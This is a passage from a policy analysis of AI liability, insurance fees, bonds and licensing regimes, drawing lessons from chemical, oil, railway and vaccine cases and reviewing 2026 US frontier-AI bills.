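The nuclear scheme is a poor model for such a fee. The government once charged operators for its backing at a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower the charge by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

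Trout would set the AI fee with a yearly survey of experts, using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30 per cent of experts choose "1 in 1,000" and the group had predicted 15 per cent, that answer scores the natural logarithm of 30/15, or about 0.69. If the group had predicted 60 per cent, that answer would score about −0.69. In theory, an expert who thinks most of the others are being honest will expect to score highest by being honest too.

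Developers would take part because they know their models best, but they would also want to report low risks. Trout would therefore ignore each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, and ensure that independent experts far outnumbered developers.

The government would spend the fees on safety research, adding more to projects that several developers support. In the simplest version, it sets a project's total funding by adding the square roots of the developers' contributions and squaring the sum. If one developer gives a project $9 million, the government adds nothing. If nine developers give $1 million each, the project gets $81 million, of which the government pays $72 million. The formula favours research that benefits the whole industry, which each developer would otherwise leave the others to fund.

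The survey could lead experts to report their honest estimates, but those estimates could still be wrong. Nobody can check a 1-in-1,000 estimate against a long record of catastrophes, and experts who share a mistaken belief would score well for repeating it. Trout also suggests basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Weil's objection to a tax based on size would apply to the fee unless the survey also asked about each developer's safeguards and release plans.

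### The hidden subsidy in a cap

A limit on liability subsidizes developers unless someone charges them for the losses above it. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. With a $200 billion limit, the developer and its insurers bear $20 million of that, and the public bears the other $80 million without a vote.

Estimates of the subsidy that nuclear power receives from its liability cap vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it in 1990 at about $22 million a year per reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about accidents that have never happened, and an estimate for AI would depend on even weaker evidence.

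Trout answers that the existing subsidy is larger. A developer with $20 billion and no insurance bears only $2 million a year of expected harm in this example, so a fully funded $200 billion limit would increase its burden tenfold. That is a good argument for a limit that someone has funded. If the law set the limit at $20 billion because insurers would cover no more, it would reduce what Anthropic or Google might have to pay and give the public little in return. Charging developers for government cover could remove the subsidy, but only if the fee was roughly right.

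Poor data weakens private insurance in the same way. Trout accepts that insurers will find it hard to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, but he argues that they can still charge by obvious measures, such as the number of users and the industries that use the model. This would discourage risky expansion, even if it gave developers little reason to improve their safeguards. But nobody knows how many people use a model whose weights have been published, and any count may miss the most dangerous users.

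### Developers who earn nothing from use

A developer that gives away its model's weights cannot pass the cost of insurance on to the people who use them, but its premium would reflect everything that strangers might do with them. In the $70 million example from the dispute over SB 1047, a fair premium for full cover would be $100 million a year, ten times what the developer earned from publishing the weights.

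A subsidy like the one Weil proposes could pay the developer for the benefits to other people. But officials might be tempted to exempt popular projects from insurance instead, which would leave victims of misuse to bear the cost.

Yearly policies are also a poor fit for published weights. An insurer can threaten to cancel the cover of a company that hosts a model unless the company fixes a fault, and the company can fix it or close the service. Once a developer has published its weights, it can stop paying premiums or go out of business while people continue to use the copies. Many liability policies cover only claims that victims make while the policy is in force, so an attack two years later might not be insured.

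A law could require the developer to buy several years of insurance before publication. At $100 million a year, insuring the five years of liability in the ARCH Act would cost about $500 million in advance. Large companies could pay that, but most universities and small companies could not, so the requirement would be much like a ban for them. Developers in other countries could ignore it, and attackers could download their models instead.

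## What liability has done in other dangerous industries

Chemical companies, oil drillers and petrol stations have faced liability for decades, and economists have tried to measure whether it made them more careful. Comparing places with and without strict rules can mislead, because a place with many accidents has more reason to adopt them. Most of the better studies use a legal change that affected some companies but not similar ones. Some of these changes altered how much money was available to claimants, and one altered how insurers priced the risk. There is less evidence about the effect of the legal rule itself.

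### Strict liability and chemical spills

Since 1980, the federal Superfund law has made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up America's worst contaminated sites. Most states have similar laws for less serious sites. The number of states imposing strict liability under these laws rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, while the rest required proof of negligence. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) used the differences between states to estimate how strict liability affected injuries from chemical spills.

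In a simple comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states that relied on negligence. When Alberini and Austin allowed for lasting differences between states, the gap shrank to about 40 per cent.

But states with many past spills were also more likely to adopt strict liability. When Alberini and Austin accounted for this in their model, the result reversed, and strict liability appeared to cut injuries by about half. Among the states that already had the rule, injuries fell by roughly 10 per cent over five years.

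The estimated effect of strict liability on spills changes sign depending on the method. Alberini and Austin used past spills to predict which states would adopt strict liability, but past spills may also predict future spills regardless of the liability rule. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* again found that strict liability made spills rarer and less severe, but only when the model accounted for states' reasons for adopting it. The research gives some support to strict liability over negligence, but it is weak evidence of how large the advantage is.

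### Moving dangerous work to smaller companies

A large company can also respond to liability by paying a smaller one to do the dangerous work. In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm run by two former Allied employees, and would buy the finished pesticide from it. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. As Alberini and Austin recount, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined the small firm $3.8 million, but the firm was worth only $32 and never paid.

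Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the economy. They studied hazards that make workers ill many years after exposure, which gives a small firm time to close before anyone sues. They linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to a substantial shift in how fast small corporations entered risky industries, and concluded that large companies were probably splitting off hazardous tasks to protect their assets.

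Their evidence concerns a change in the liability rule, but the response they describe depends on firms' ability to pay. The evidence is also indirect, because stricter liability can draw new firms into an industry through ordinary market forces, even if every firm can pay its debts. A rise in small firms therefore doesn't prove that anyone was evading liability. The later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily growing in number.

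### Whose money pays for the clean-up

Court rulings on parent companies and bankruptcy give a cleaner test of the effect of ability to pay, because the polluter was strictly liable before and after each ruling. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for the clean-up costs of an insolvent subsidiary. Some federal appeals courts had held parents liable only for being able to control a subsidiary. Others already used a narrower standard, so the ruling changed little for companies in their regions.

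Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared factories in the two groups of regions. Over the next five years, factories whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also cut pollution-preventing changes to their production processes by 15 to 17 per cent. Output and employment barely changed, which suggests that the factories polluted more because they took less care, not because they made more goods. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already less able to pay, as the theory of the judgment-proof firm predicts.

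The *Apex Oil* case had the opposite effect. A bankrupt company can normally cancel many of its old debts, and courts had often treated clean-up duties as debts. But a federal trial court in 2008 and an appeals court a year later ruled that Apex Oil still had to clean up a site it had polluted before its bankruptcy in the 1980s. Money a company spends on such a clean-up can't go to its lenders.

Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, studied companies that operated only in the three states under that appeals court. These companies cut their on-site toxic releases by 12 to 30 per cent, according to NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*. Many of their lenders also added stricter terms about toxic waste to their loans.

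Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, looked for the effect in 563 public companies nationwide. Heavy polluters close to bankruptcy paid more to borrow, did more to prevent pollution and released less of the chemicals that the ruling covered. Their releases of other chemicals did not change, and neither did the emissions of financially healthy companies. A general trend towards cleaner industry is hard to square with that pattern. However, the ruling formally bound courts in only one region, and Starks, commenting on the nationwide research, asked for evidence that the rest of the country had quickly followed it. Chen and colleagues answer that the Justice Department and consultants soon stressed the ruling's national importance.

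Companies also seem to take less care as they run out of money. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) followed about 350 companies that had permits to discharge waste into public waterways and eventually went bankrupt. As bankruptcy approached, the rate at which they exceeded their permits rose by 50 per cent. After they filed, the rate returned to its earlier level. Ohlrogge argues that the shareholders who control a failing company have little left to lose, while bankruptcy shifts control towards creditors, who have more to lose. This evidence is less conclusive than the court rulings, because a company short of cash may simply be unable to afford to maintain its equipment.

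### Texas makes drillers post bonds

Oil drillers have to seal wells that stop producing, because unsealed wells can leak into groundwater. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond, a guarantee that an outside company will pay for the clean-up if the driller doesn't. Drillers had to comply when they renewed their yearly licences, starting in March 2002. Their responsibilities stayed the same, but the bond made it harder for them to escape the cost through bankruptcy and gave the companies selling bonds a reason to charge risky drillers more.

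*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to show that the smallest drillers left the industry in large numbers that year, while the largest hardly reacted.

| Size of driller | Left the industry, 2001 | Left, 2002 (bonds begin) | Left, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
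| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Boomhower found that after the change, drillers leaving the industry abandoned about three unsealed wells a month across the state, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 per cent, or by 51 per cent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures are less certain because blowouts are rare, and Boomhower had only statewide counts that could not be reliably matched to individual drillers.

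The improvement came partly from drillers that stayed and took more care, and partly from the departure of those with the worst records. Most of the departing drillers' production passed to larger companies with better records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations by large drillers did not change meaningfully, as one would expect if the law mattered only to companies that could not have paid for the damage.

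The bonds achieved this even though they were far too small to cover the clean-up. In 2015 they paid for only a sixth of what Texas spent on it (Pulitzer Center, 2021). The state now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 abandoned wells, and another 159,000 inactive wells (Insurance Journal, *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans*, 2026). A modest bond can evidently drive out the most reckless operators and still leave the public paying for most of the clean-up.

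Drillers can also sell a well before they have to pay to seal it. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026), Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman traced wells in four states over three decades and found that those earning little were the most likely to be sold, often to smaller companies. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that five years after a sale, a well that had stopped producing was 5 percentage points less likely to be properly sealed than one that had never been sold. Some sales make sense, because a small company with low costs can keep a poor well running for longer. But this is firmer evidence than Ringleb and Wiggins had that dangerous assets end up with owners who can't pay the liabilities that come with them.

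### Who insures the fuel tanks

Underground fuel tanks at petrol stations corrode and leak. From the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to provide it. The funds charged every station the same price regardless of how old its tanks were, so an owner saved nothing on cover by replacing a rusty tank.

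By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its own and sent tank owners to private insurers, which charged more for tanks that were likely to leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked then dropped by more than 20 per cent relative to nearby states. It estimated that the change prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million in clean-up costs.

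Owners had comparable cover before and after, so the comparison isolates the effect of pricing. It shows that insurance priced according to risk is better than insurance that isn't, but not that insurance is better than no insurance. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that fines after a leak do little because small stations go bankrupt, and that stations may ignore rules about tank maintenance.

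### The railway that could not pay

These studies all count frequent events, so they provide little evidence about a single disaster that costs more than the company responsible could pay, as happened in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic.

On the night of 5 July 2013, a driver for the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few handbrakes. A fire broke out on the locomotive, firefighters shut off its engine, and the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people and destroying the town centre.

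The railway had about 250 miles of track in Quebec, and its parent company had about the same in Maine and Vermont, according to Richter's *Nineteenth Report of the Monitor* (2015). The railway carried C$25 million of liability insurance, about 5 per cent of the C$460 million fund that eventually compensated the victims. The Canadian company filed for protection from its creditors on 6 August, a month after the explosion. The railway later sold for about US$16 million.

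Almost all the compensation therefore came from other companies. The victims' lawyers had sued businesses connected with the oil or the train, including Irving Oil, Shell, ConocoPhillips and General Electric (Insurance Journal, 2015). Most had strong arguments that the crash was not their fault, but they agreed to contribute to end the lawsuits against them. The creditors accepted the plan unanimously in June 2015, but the Quebec Superior Court's *Judgment on Motion to Approve the Plan of Arrangement* (2015) records that one company opposed it.

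That company was Canadian Pacific, which had carried the oil for part of its journey before handing it over. Of the 24 companies in the class action, it was the only one that refused to pay into the fund (CFJC Today's *Court of Appeal upholds ruling that CP Rail was not liable* (2025)). Quebec's government sued Canadian Pacific for C$409 million. After a nine-month trial, a court ruled in 2022 that the small railway was liable and Canadian Pacific was not. Quebec's Court of Appeal agreed, holding that the faults of the driver and his employer were the only direct cause, according to a summary by SOQUIJ, which publishes the province's legal decisions. In May 2026, almost 13 years after the explosion, the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case (paNOW's *Lac-Mégantic* (2026)).

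About C$114 million of the fund went to a trust for the families of the dead (Insurance Business' *Lac-Megantic settlement enters crucial stage*), or roughly C$2.4 million for each person killed. Governments had paid for much of the emergency work and rebuilding, and an earlier version of the plan would have given them the largest share, C$123 million, according to ABI's *MM&amp;A Railway Proposes Payments to Victim Fund*.

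The victims received substantial compensation, but the outcome did little to make liability a deterrent. The railway, which decided how to crew and secure its trains, could lose no more than its modest assets. The companies that paid had much less control over the brakes. Canadian Pacific's victory also suggests that companies in that position may do better by refusing to settle. Canada later raised the compulsory insurance for railways to as much as C$1 billion, depending on how much dangerous cargo they carry, and put a levy on crude oil shipments to pay for losses above the insured amount.

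### The oil company that could

Three years earlier, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico had killed 11 workers and released oil into the sea for 87 days. BP, which owned most of the well, was one of the largest companies in the world. Federal law required it to pay for the clean-up but capped its liability for other people's losses at $75 million, unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP said it would not rely on the cap, and a judge later found that it had been grossly negligent.

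BP put the total cost at around $65 billion before tax, including clean-up, compensation and penalties. It sold oilfields and other assets to raise money, agreed to pay some of the larger settlements over more than 15 years, and never went bankrupt.

BP's blowout in the Gulf shows that a company able to pay for a disaster may still not take enough care to prevent it. BP had plenty to lose, and five years earlier an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people. Perhaps its managers underestimated the danger, or gained personally from cutting costs. One disaster cannot show that liability fails to deter large companies, because nobody can count the blowouts that fear of liability has prevented.

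If Anthropic's model enabled a $20 billion attack, the company could pay much as BP did. A small developer's victims would be in the same position as the people of Lac-Mégantic, and would look for someone richer to sue, perhaps an investor or the cloud company that supplied the computers. Canadian Pacific's case suggests that it can be hard to win against a company further from the harm. Even the richest AI companies may be less able to pay than BP was, because BP's remaining oilfields kept their value after the spill, whereas an AI developer's customers might leave.

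### Which results should hold for AI

The finding most likely to hold for AI developers is that companies take less care when someone else will bear the loss. It appears in the *Bestfoods* and *Apex Oil* studies and in Texas, across different hazards and whether the law made companies bear more of the loss or less. It depends on how companies weigh costs, and very little on how wells or chemicals behave. A bond in Texas cut blowouts by 69 per cent, but that figure is not a basis for predicting how much a bond for AI developers would cut misuse.

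Even the direction of liability's effect depends on victims being able to trace the harm. Contaminated soil stays in place, and investigators can test it for chemicals the factory used. Logs could similarly help trace misuse of a hosted model. But if attackers use a downloaded model, the developer may have no such logs, and a law that only increased its ability to pay might change little.

Because some AI developers borrow heavily, their lenders would probably also react as lenders did after *Apex Oil*. In the earlier example, the developer had pledged $15 billion of its $20 billion of data centres to lenders. If the law required victims to be paid first, they could claim against all $20 billion, and lenders would have a reason to ask about safeguards before lending. The clean-up cases don't show whether this would work as well for misuse. A company can still clean up a site after bankruptcy,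 but it can't undo a blackout, so victims would need their claims for money to take priority, and *Apex Oil* did not give anyone that priority.

Large companies would also have reason to move dangerous work to small ones. That could be easier with AI than with pesticides, because a company can copy a model's weights to a new business without building a factory. The cost of training limits who can create the most capable models, but a small company that has the weights could still release them. A law that made only the releasing company liable would encourage arrangements like the one Allied Chemical made with Life Sciences Products.

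The fuel-tank result is much less likely to apply to catastrophes. The EPA estimated that American tanks leaked about 6,300 times a year, which gave insurers plenty of claims to learn from. Insurers also knew that steel rusts and that double-walled tanks almost never leak from corrosion, and rust does not adapt to new defences as criminals do. Insurance might work similarly for common misuse of hosted models, such as fraud, because insurers would soon learn from claims which precautions helped. Trout is more hopeful about catastrophes, because he thinks insurers have the most to correct where customers put little pressure on a company to protect strangers. That is a reason to expect a greater need for supervision, but the result from Michigan's petrol stations is not evidence that insurers could supply it.

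Weil's plan for punitive damages assumes that precautions against small incidents also reduce the chance of large ones. Texas offers some support for this, because minor violations and blowouts fell together there, and the same law seems to have reduced both. Misuse of AI may not follow that pattern, since a filter that stops people writing scam emails might do nothing to stop someone developing a pathogen.

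The evidence from other industries is weaker still for AI because attackers can choose among models. Suppose ten drillers each cause ten blowouts a decade, and liability drives nine of them to stop drilling. If nobody replaces them, 90 of the 100 blowouts disappear. But if attackers use ten equally good models for ten attacks each, and nine developers withdraw theirs, the attackers can all switch to the tenth, and there may still be 100 attacks. Liability would then prevent few attacks until it reached almost every developer whose model was good enough, including those abroad.

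Drillers and petrol stations kept control of their wells and tanks, so they could repair them after the law changed. A developer that has published its model's weights no longer controls them, so a new liability rule can affect only its future releases. The gradual 10 per cent fall in spill injuries over five years is a poor guide to how liability would affect an industry whose leading models change within months.

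Researchers will probably never be able to test directly whether liability deters the largest harms. If catastrophes came about 200 years apart, as in the earlier example of five developers, a rule that cut the risk by a fifth would lengthen the gap to about 250 years. Nobody could detect that difference in a few years of records. Any evidence would have to come from smaller incidents and from what developers do before release.

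### When lawsuits drive out something useful

The opposite danger is that liability stops companies from doing something whose benefits exceed its harm. In the standard example, parents in the 1980s sued American vaccine makers over a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for brain damage in their children. Doctors later traced some cases of the brain damage to a genetic form of epilepsy.

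Families filed only nine suits over the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its yearly sales of the vaccine, and its production problems in 1984 led to shortages. The private-market price of a dose rose from less than 50 cents in 1982 to more than $11 in 1986.

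Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Injured families now claim first from a public fund, funded by a tax on each dose, and do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The act also sharply restricts lawsuits against manufacturers.

Companies left the market in Texas as well, but larger drillers with better records replaced most of the lost production. After two vaccine makers left, the country depended on one factory for a vaccine that also protects unvaccinated people. Whether a company's exit does harm depends on what it contributed and who can replace it.

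In the earlier $70 million example, liability led a developer to keep its weights private even though publishing them would have benefited society. The vaccine makers' withdrawal shows that companies do make such decisions. Lederle could at least raise its price to cover lawsuits. Developers that give their models away have no price to raise, so they may be even quicker to withdraw.

Open-weight models have more suppliers than the vaccine did, so one company's withdrawal would matter less unless the same law led the others to withdraw too. Congress also had a much easier judgment to make about the vaccine, because decades of use had shown that it saved many more children than it could have injured. Nobody has comparable evidence about publishing a model that can help people attack a power grid.

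## Licensing and release restrictions under the same tests

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it. A narrower restriction leaves most releases alone but lets the government delay or stop particular ones. No American statute requires a licence for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, but several proposals in Congress in December 2026 would let the government block such a model's release.

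### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Federal policy later turned against regulation, until the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in 2026. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the administration considered requiring approval before models are released, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. In December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as a full licensing system.

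A licensing law needs a clear threshold so that developers know whether they must apply. Computing power is a common choice because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would not require licenses, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its July 2026 version, which Trahan has since revised, would have required continuing outside assessments only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A small company that trained an equally dangerous model would have had to do little more than publish reports and give notice of serious incidents. The official in charge could raise these thresholds, but if training becomes more efficient, there will be more need to lower them.

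Testers would then try to make the model in the blackout case break into a simulated electricity company. A developer that wanted to publish the weights would also have to test a copy with its refusals removed, because attackers would use that version. MONITOR and FRONTIER leave this testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have made testing by the Department of Energy compulsory before release and fined violators daily.

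The regulator then compares the results with a standard. FRONTIER's July version treated a developer's precautions as acceptable if they made the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A licensing agency could use the same standard, though it would have to estimate benefits to millions of strangers. Under a typical licence, the developer must show that the model is safe enough, so the model stays unreleased if the tests are inconclusive.

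A regulator can attach conditions to its approval. It could let the developer in the blackout case host its model but not publish the weights, or require it to give electricity companies early access. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 plan, published by the Office of Sen. Blumenthal, tied licences to risk management, testing and reports of harmful incidents.

A developer that disagreed with a refusal could ask for a hearing and then go to court. The law would need deadlines for both, because a model can lose much of its commercial value in a few months.

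If a new danger appeared after release, the regulator could suspend the licence. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, which would enable them to comply (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). If the weights had already been published, suspension would stop official downloads, but existing copies would still work.

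### Stopping one release at a time

Without a licensing system, a developer may release its model unless somebody with authority stops it. If tests are inconclusive, the model is released, whereas a licensing system would have blocked it.

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care to design their models to prevent catastrophes. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the models, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan. The government could also block some releases, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was over who would run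 the tests.

Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill, whose contents Politico reported in October. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model's release or use if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of a catastrophe, meaning damage above $1 billion, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

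The blackout would exceed the $1 billion threshold, but the government would struggle to show before release that it was imminent. A judge would probably not call a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 imminent, even one that would cost $100 billion. A judge could also be too late to prevent a release, because evaluators would assess models periodically and the developer might publish the weights before they finished.

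FRONTIER's July version would have let the Commerce Secretary act without going to court first. A provisional order could suspend a model for 45 days. A final order required a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasted 90 days, renewable only after a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the Secretary had to justify the order. This process is faster than asking a judge, but it also requires an imminent danger.

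Senator Maria Cantwell's framework comes closer to a licence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write safety standards, and developers could not release covered models until an independent audit confirmed that the models met them (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). The framework leaves penalties undecided.

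| Proposal | What would stop a release | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | A government decision, with a challenge in federal court | No text published by mid-September 2026; talks at a standstill on 29 September |
| Cantwell's framework | Lack of a successful independent audit | Principles without legislative text, 7 October |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | With lawmakers, October |
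| FRONTIER Act (July terms) | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Revised bill before Congress, 4 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet federal standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft, 4 December |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of government approval | Introduced 3 December |

Cruz said that his committee could not take up the Senate draft until after the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). President Trump had already suggested that existing powers were enough. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January 2027, and Cantwell could lead the Commerce Committee if her party wins the Senate (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The parties would still have to settle whether federal rules override state laws. Londono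 (*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, 2026) insists that federal rules must do so, while the three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

The government has already restricted AI models without any of these bills. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing in practice. Under a statute, developers could at least know in advance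 what standard they had to meet and how long a decision would take.

### Banning or delaying published weights

Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026), a report by Mozilla, which supports open models. During the same few weeks, a major American developer resumed publishing weights. Cantwell's October framework proposes special standards for open models instead of a ban.

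A complete ban would be easy to administer, since officials would not have to test anything. But it would stop releases that are worth their risk, such as the one in the earlier $70 million example. Strict liability would stop that release too, but a subsidy to the developer could correct the mistake, which it could not do under a ban.

A ban limited to dangerous models would avoid some of this loss, but somebody would have to decide which models were dangerous. The government could also require a delay before release, perhaps of a year, while the developer hosted the model and watched how people tried to misuse it. Electricity companies could repair their systems during that time. The delay would achieve less if another developer published an equally capable model in the meantime.

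### What licences can do that damages cannot

The developer with $20 billion and a one-in-four chance of a judgment had an exposure of only $5 billion, too little to make it buy the $30 million safeguards. A regulator could require those safeguards whatever the developer owned, without having to prove which model future attackers would use or that their attack would fail without that model. Licensing therefore does much better than liability on two of Shavell's four tests, ability to pay and the chance of escaping a suit.

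Enforcement can bring both problems back. FRONTIER's July version set fines of up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order, but a company with almost no assets could ignore them. The bill also made wilful violations a crime, which gives managers a personal reason to comply. And a regulator can refuse a licence only to a developer it knows about, so someone has to watch for large training runs by developers who never apply.

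Administrative cost counts against licensing, as it does against regulation generally. A threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations keeps the number of models to examine manageable for now, since few organisations can afford to train models that large. More models will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

The test of who knows more about the risk is the hardest for a regulator to pass. Weil argues that approval systems depend on officials who can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which is difficult while experts disagree so widely. A licensing law can require the developer to hand over its test results, and officials can add secret intelligence about likely attackers, but neither helps if nobody has worked out what the model can do.

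Weil also objects that a developer has little reason to keep improving safety once it has approval. For a hosted model, conditions that continue after approval can partly address this. The objection matters less for published weights, since the developer can do little after publication. But Weil's broader point, that companies have little reason to do more than a rule requires, still applies before publication.

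### When the tests are weak

Suppose developers submit 110 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Each safe model is worth $70 million a year to society, and each dangerous one would cause a net loss of $400 million a year. The table compares three regulators, excluding their running costs.

| Regulator | Dangerous models refused | Safe models refused | Yearly effect compared with no licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
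| Accurate | 8 of 10 | 10 of 100 | Gain of $2.5 billion |
| Inaccurate and strict | 1 of 10 | 10 of 100 | Loss of $300 million |
| Inaccurate and lenient | 1 of 10 | 1 of 100 | Gain of $330 million |

The accurate regulator is well worth having, even though it refuses more safe models than dangerous ones. An inaccurate regulator does harm if it is strict. If it is lenient, it does a little good but approves nine of the ten dangerous models, and hospitals and utilities may trust its approval and neglect their own defences.

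A regulator that relies on present tests could easily make inaccurate judgments, because the tests can go out of date as quickly as the UK's trial of simulated cyberattacks did. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, praises FRONTIER for not writing today's technical standards into the statute, where they would soon be obsolete. An agency can update standards faster than Congress can, though possibly not as fast as developers release models.

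A regulator that is unsure can approve hosting first and decide later whether to allow release of the weights. It can reverse the hosting approval if that was a mistake, and users get most of the benefits while testing continues. This works less well for researchers who need the weights.

Evaluators may also hide what they find if the developer chooses and pays them. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied this in several hundred factories in Gujarat, India, that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Anthropic's draft would stop developers from tying an evaluator's pay to the result, but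 an evaluator could still fear losing the next contract, which a common fund would address better.

Officials also have a reason to refuse too often. Congress will ask why they approved a model if attackers use it to black out a city. But if they refuse one that would have helped hospitals find flaws in their software, patients harmed in a later attack will never know that the model could have helped, and they will have nobody to sue. The developer can appeal, but it considers only its own share of the loss. In the $70 million example, it would receive only $10 million of the benefits, so it might drop an appeal that society would want it to win.

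### Who gains from a licence

David Sacks, then the White House's senior adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. On this view, large developers want rules that only they can afford. If a licence cost $5 million, it would equal about 40 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or two months of revenue for a company that takes in $30 million a year.

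Anthropic's draft bill gives critics some evidence. The company wrote rules for its own regulation that would let developers pay their evaluators, bar other federal agencies from suspending a model, and cause some state rules to lapse. The bill's high threshold would also make it hard for the government to act against Anthropic's products.

But the draft would cover advanced models, which few small companies can train. A licence limited to those models would burden mainly the companies accused of wanting it. Liability can favour large companies too. Five years of full insurance cover for publishing the weights in the earlier example would cost about $500 million, a hundred times the assumed price of the licence. Legislators can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small models and choosing evaluators independently. An exemption based on a developer's revenue is riskier, because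 a small company's published weights can do as much damage as a large company's.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

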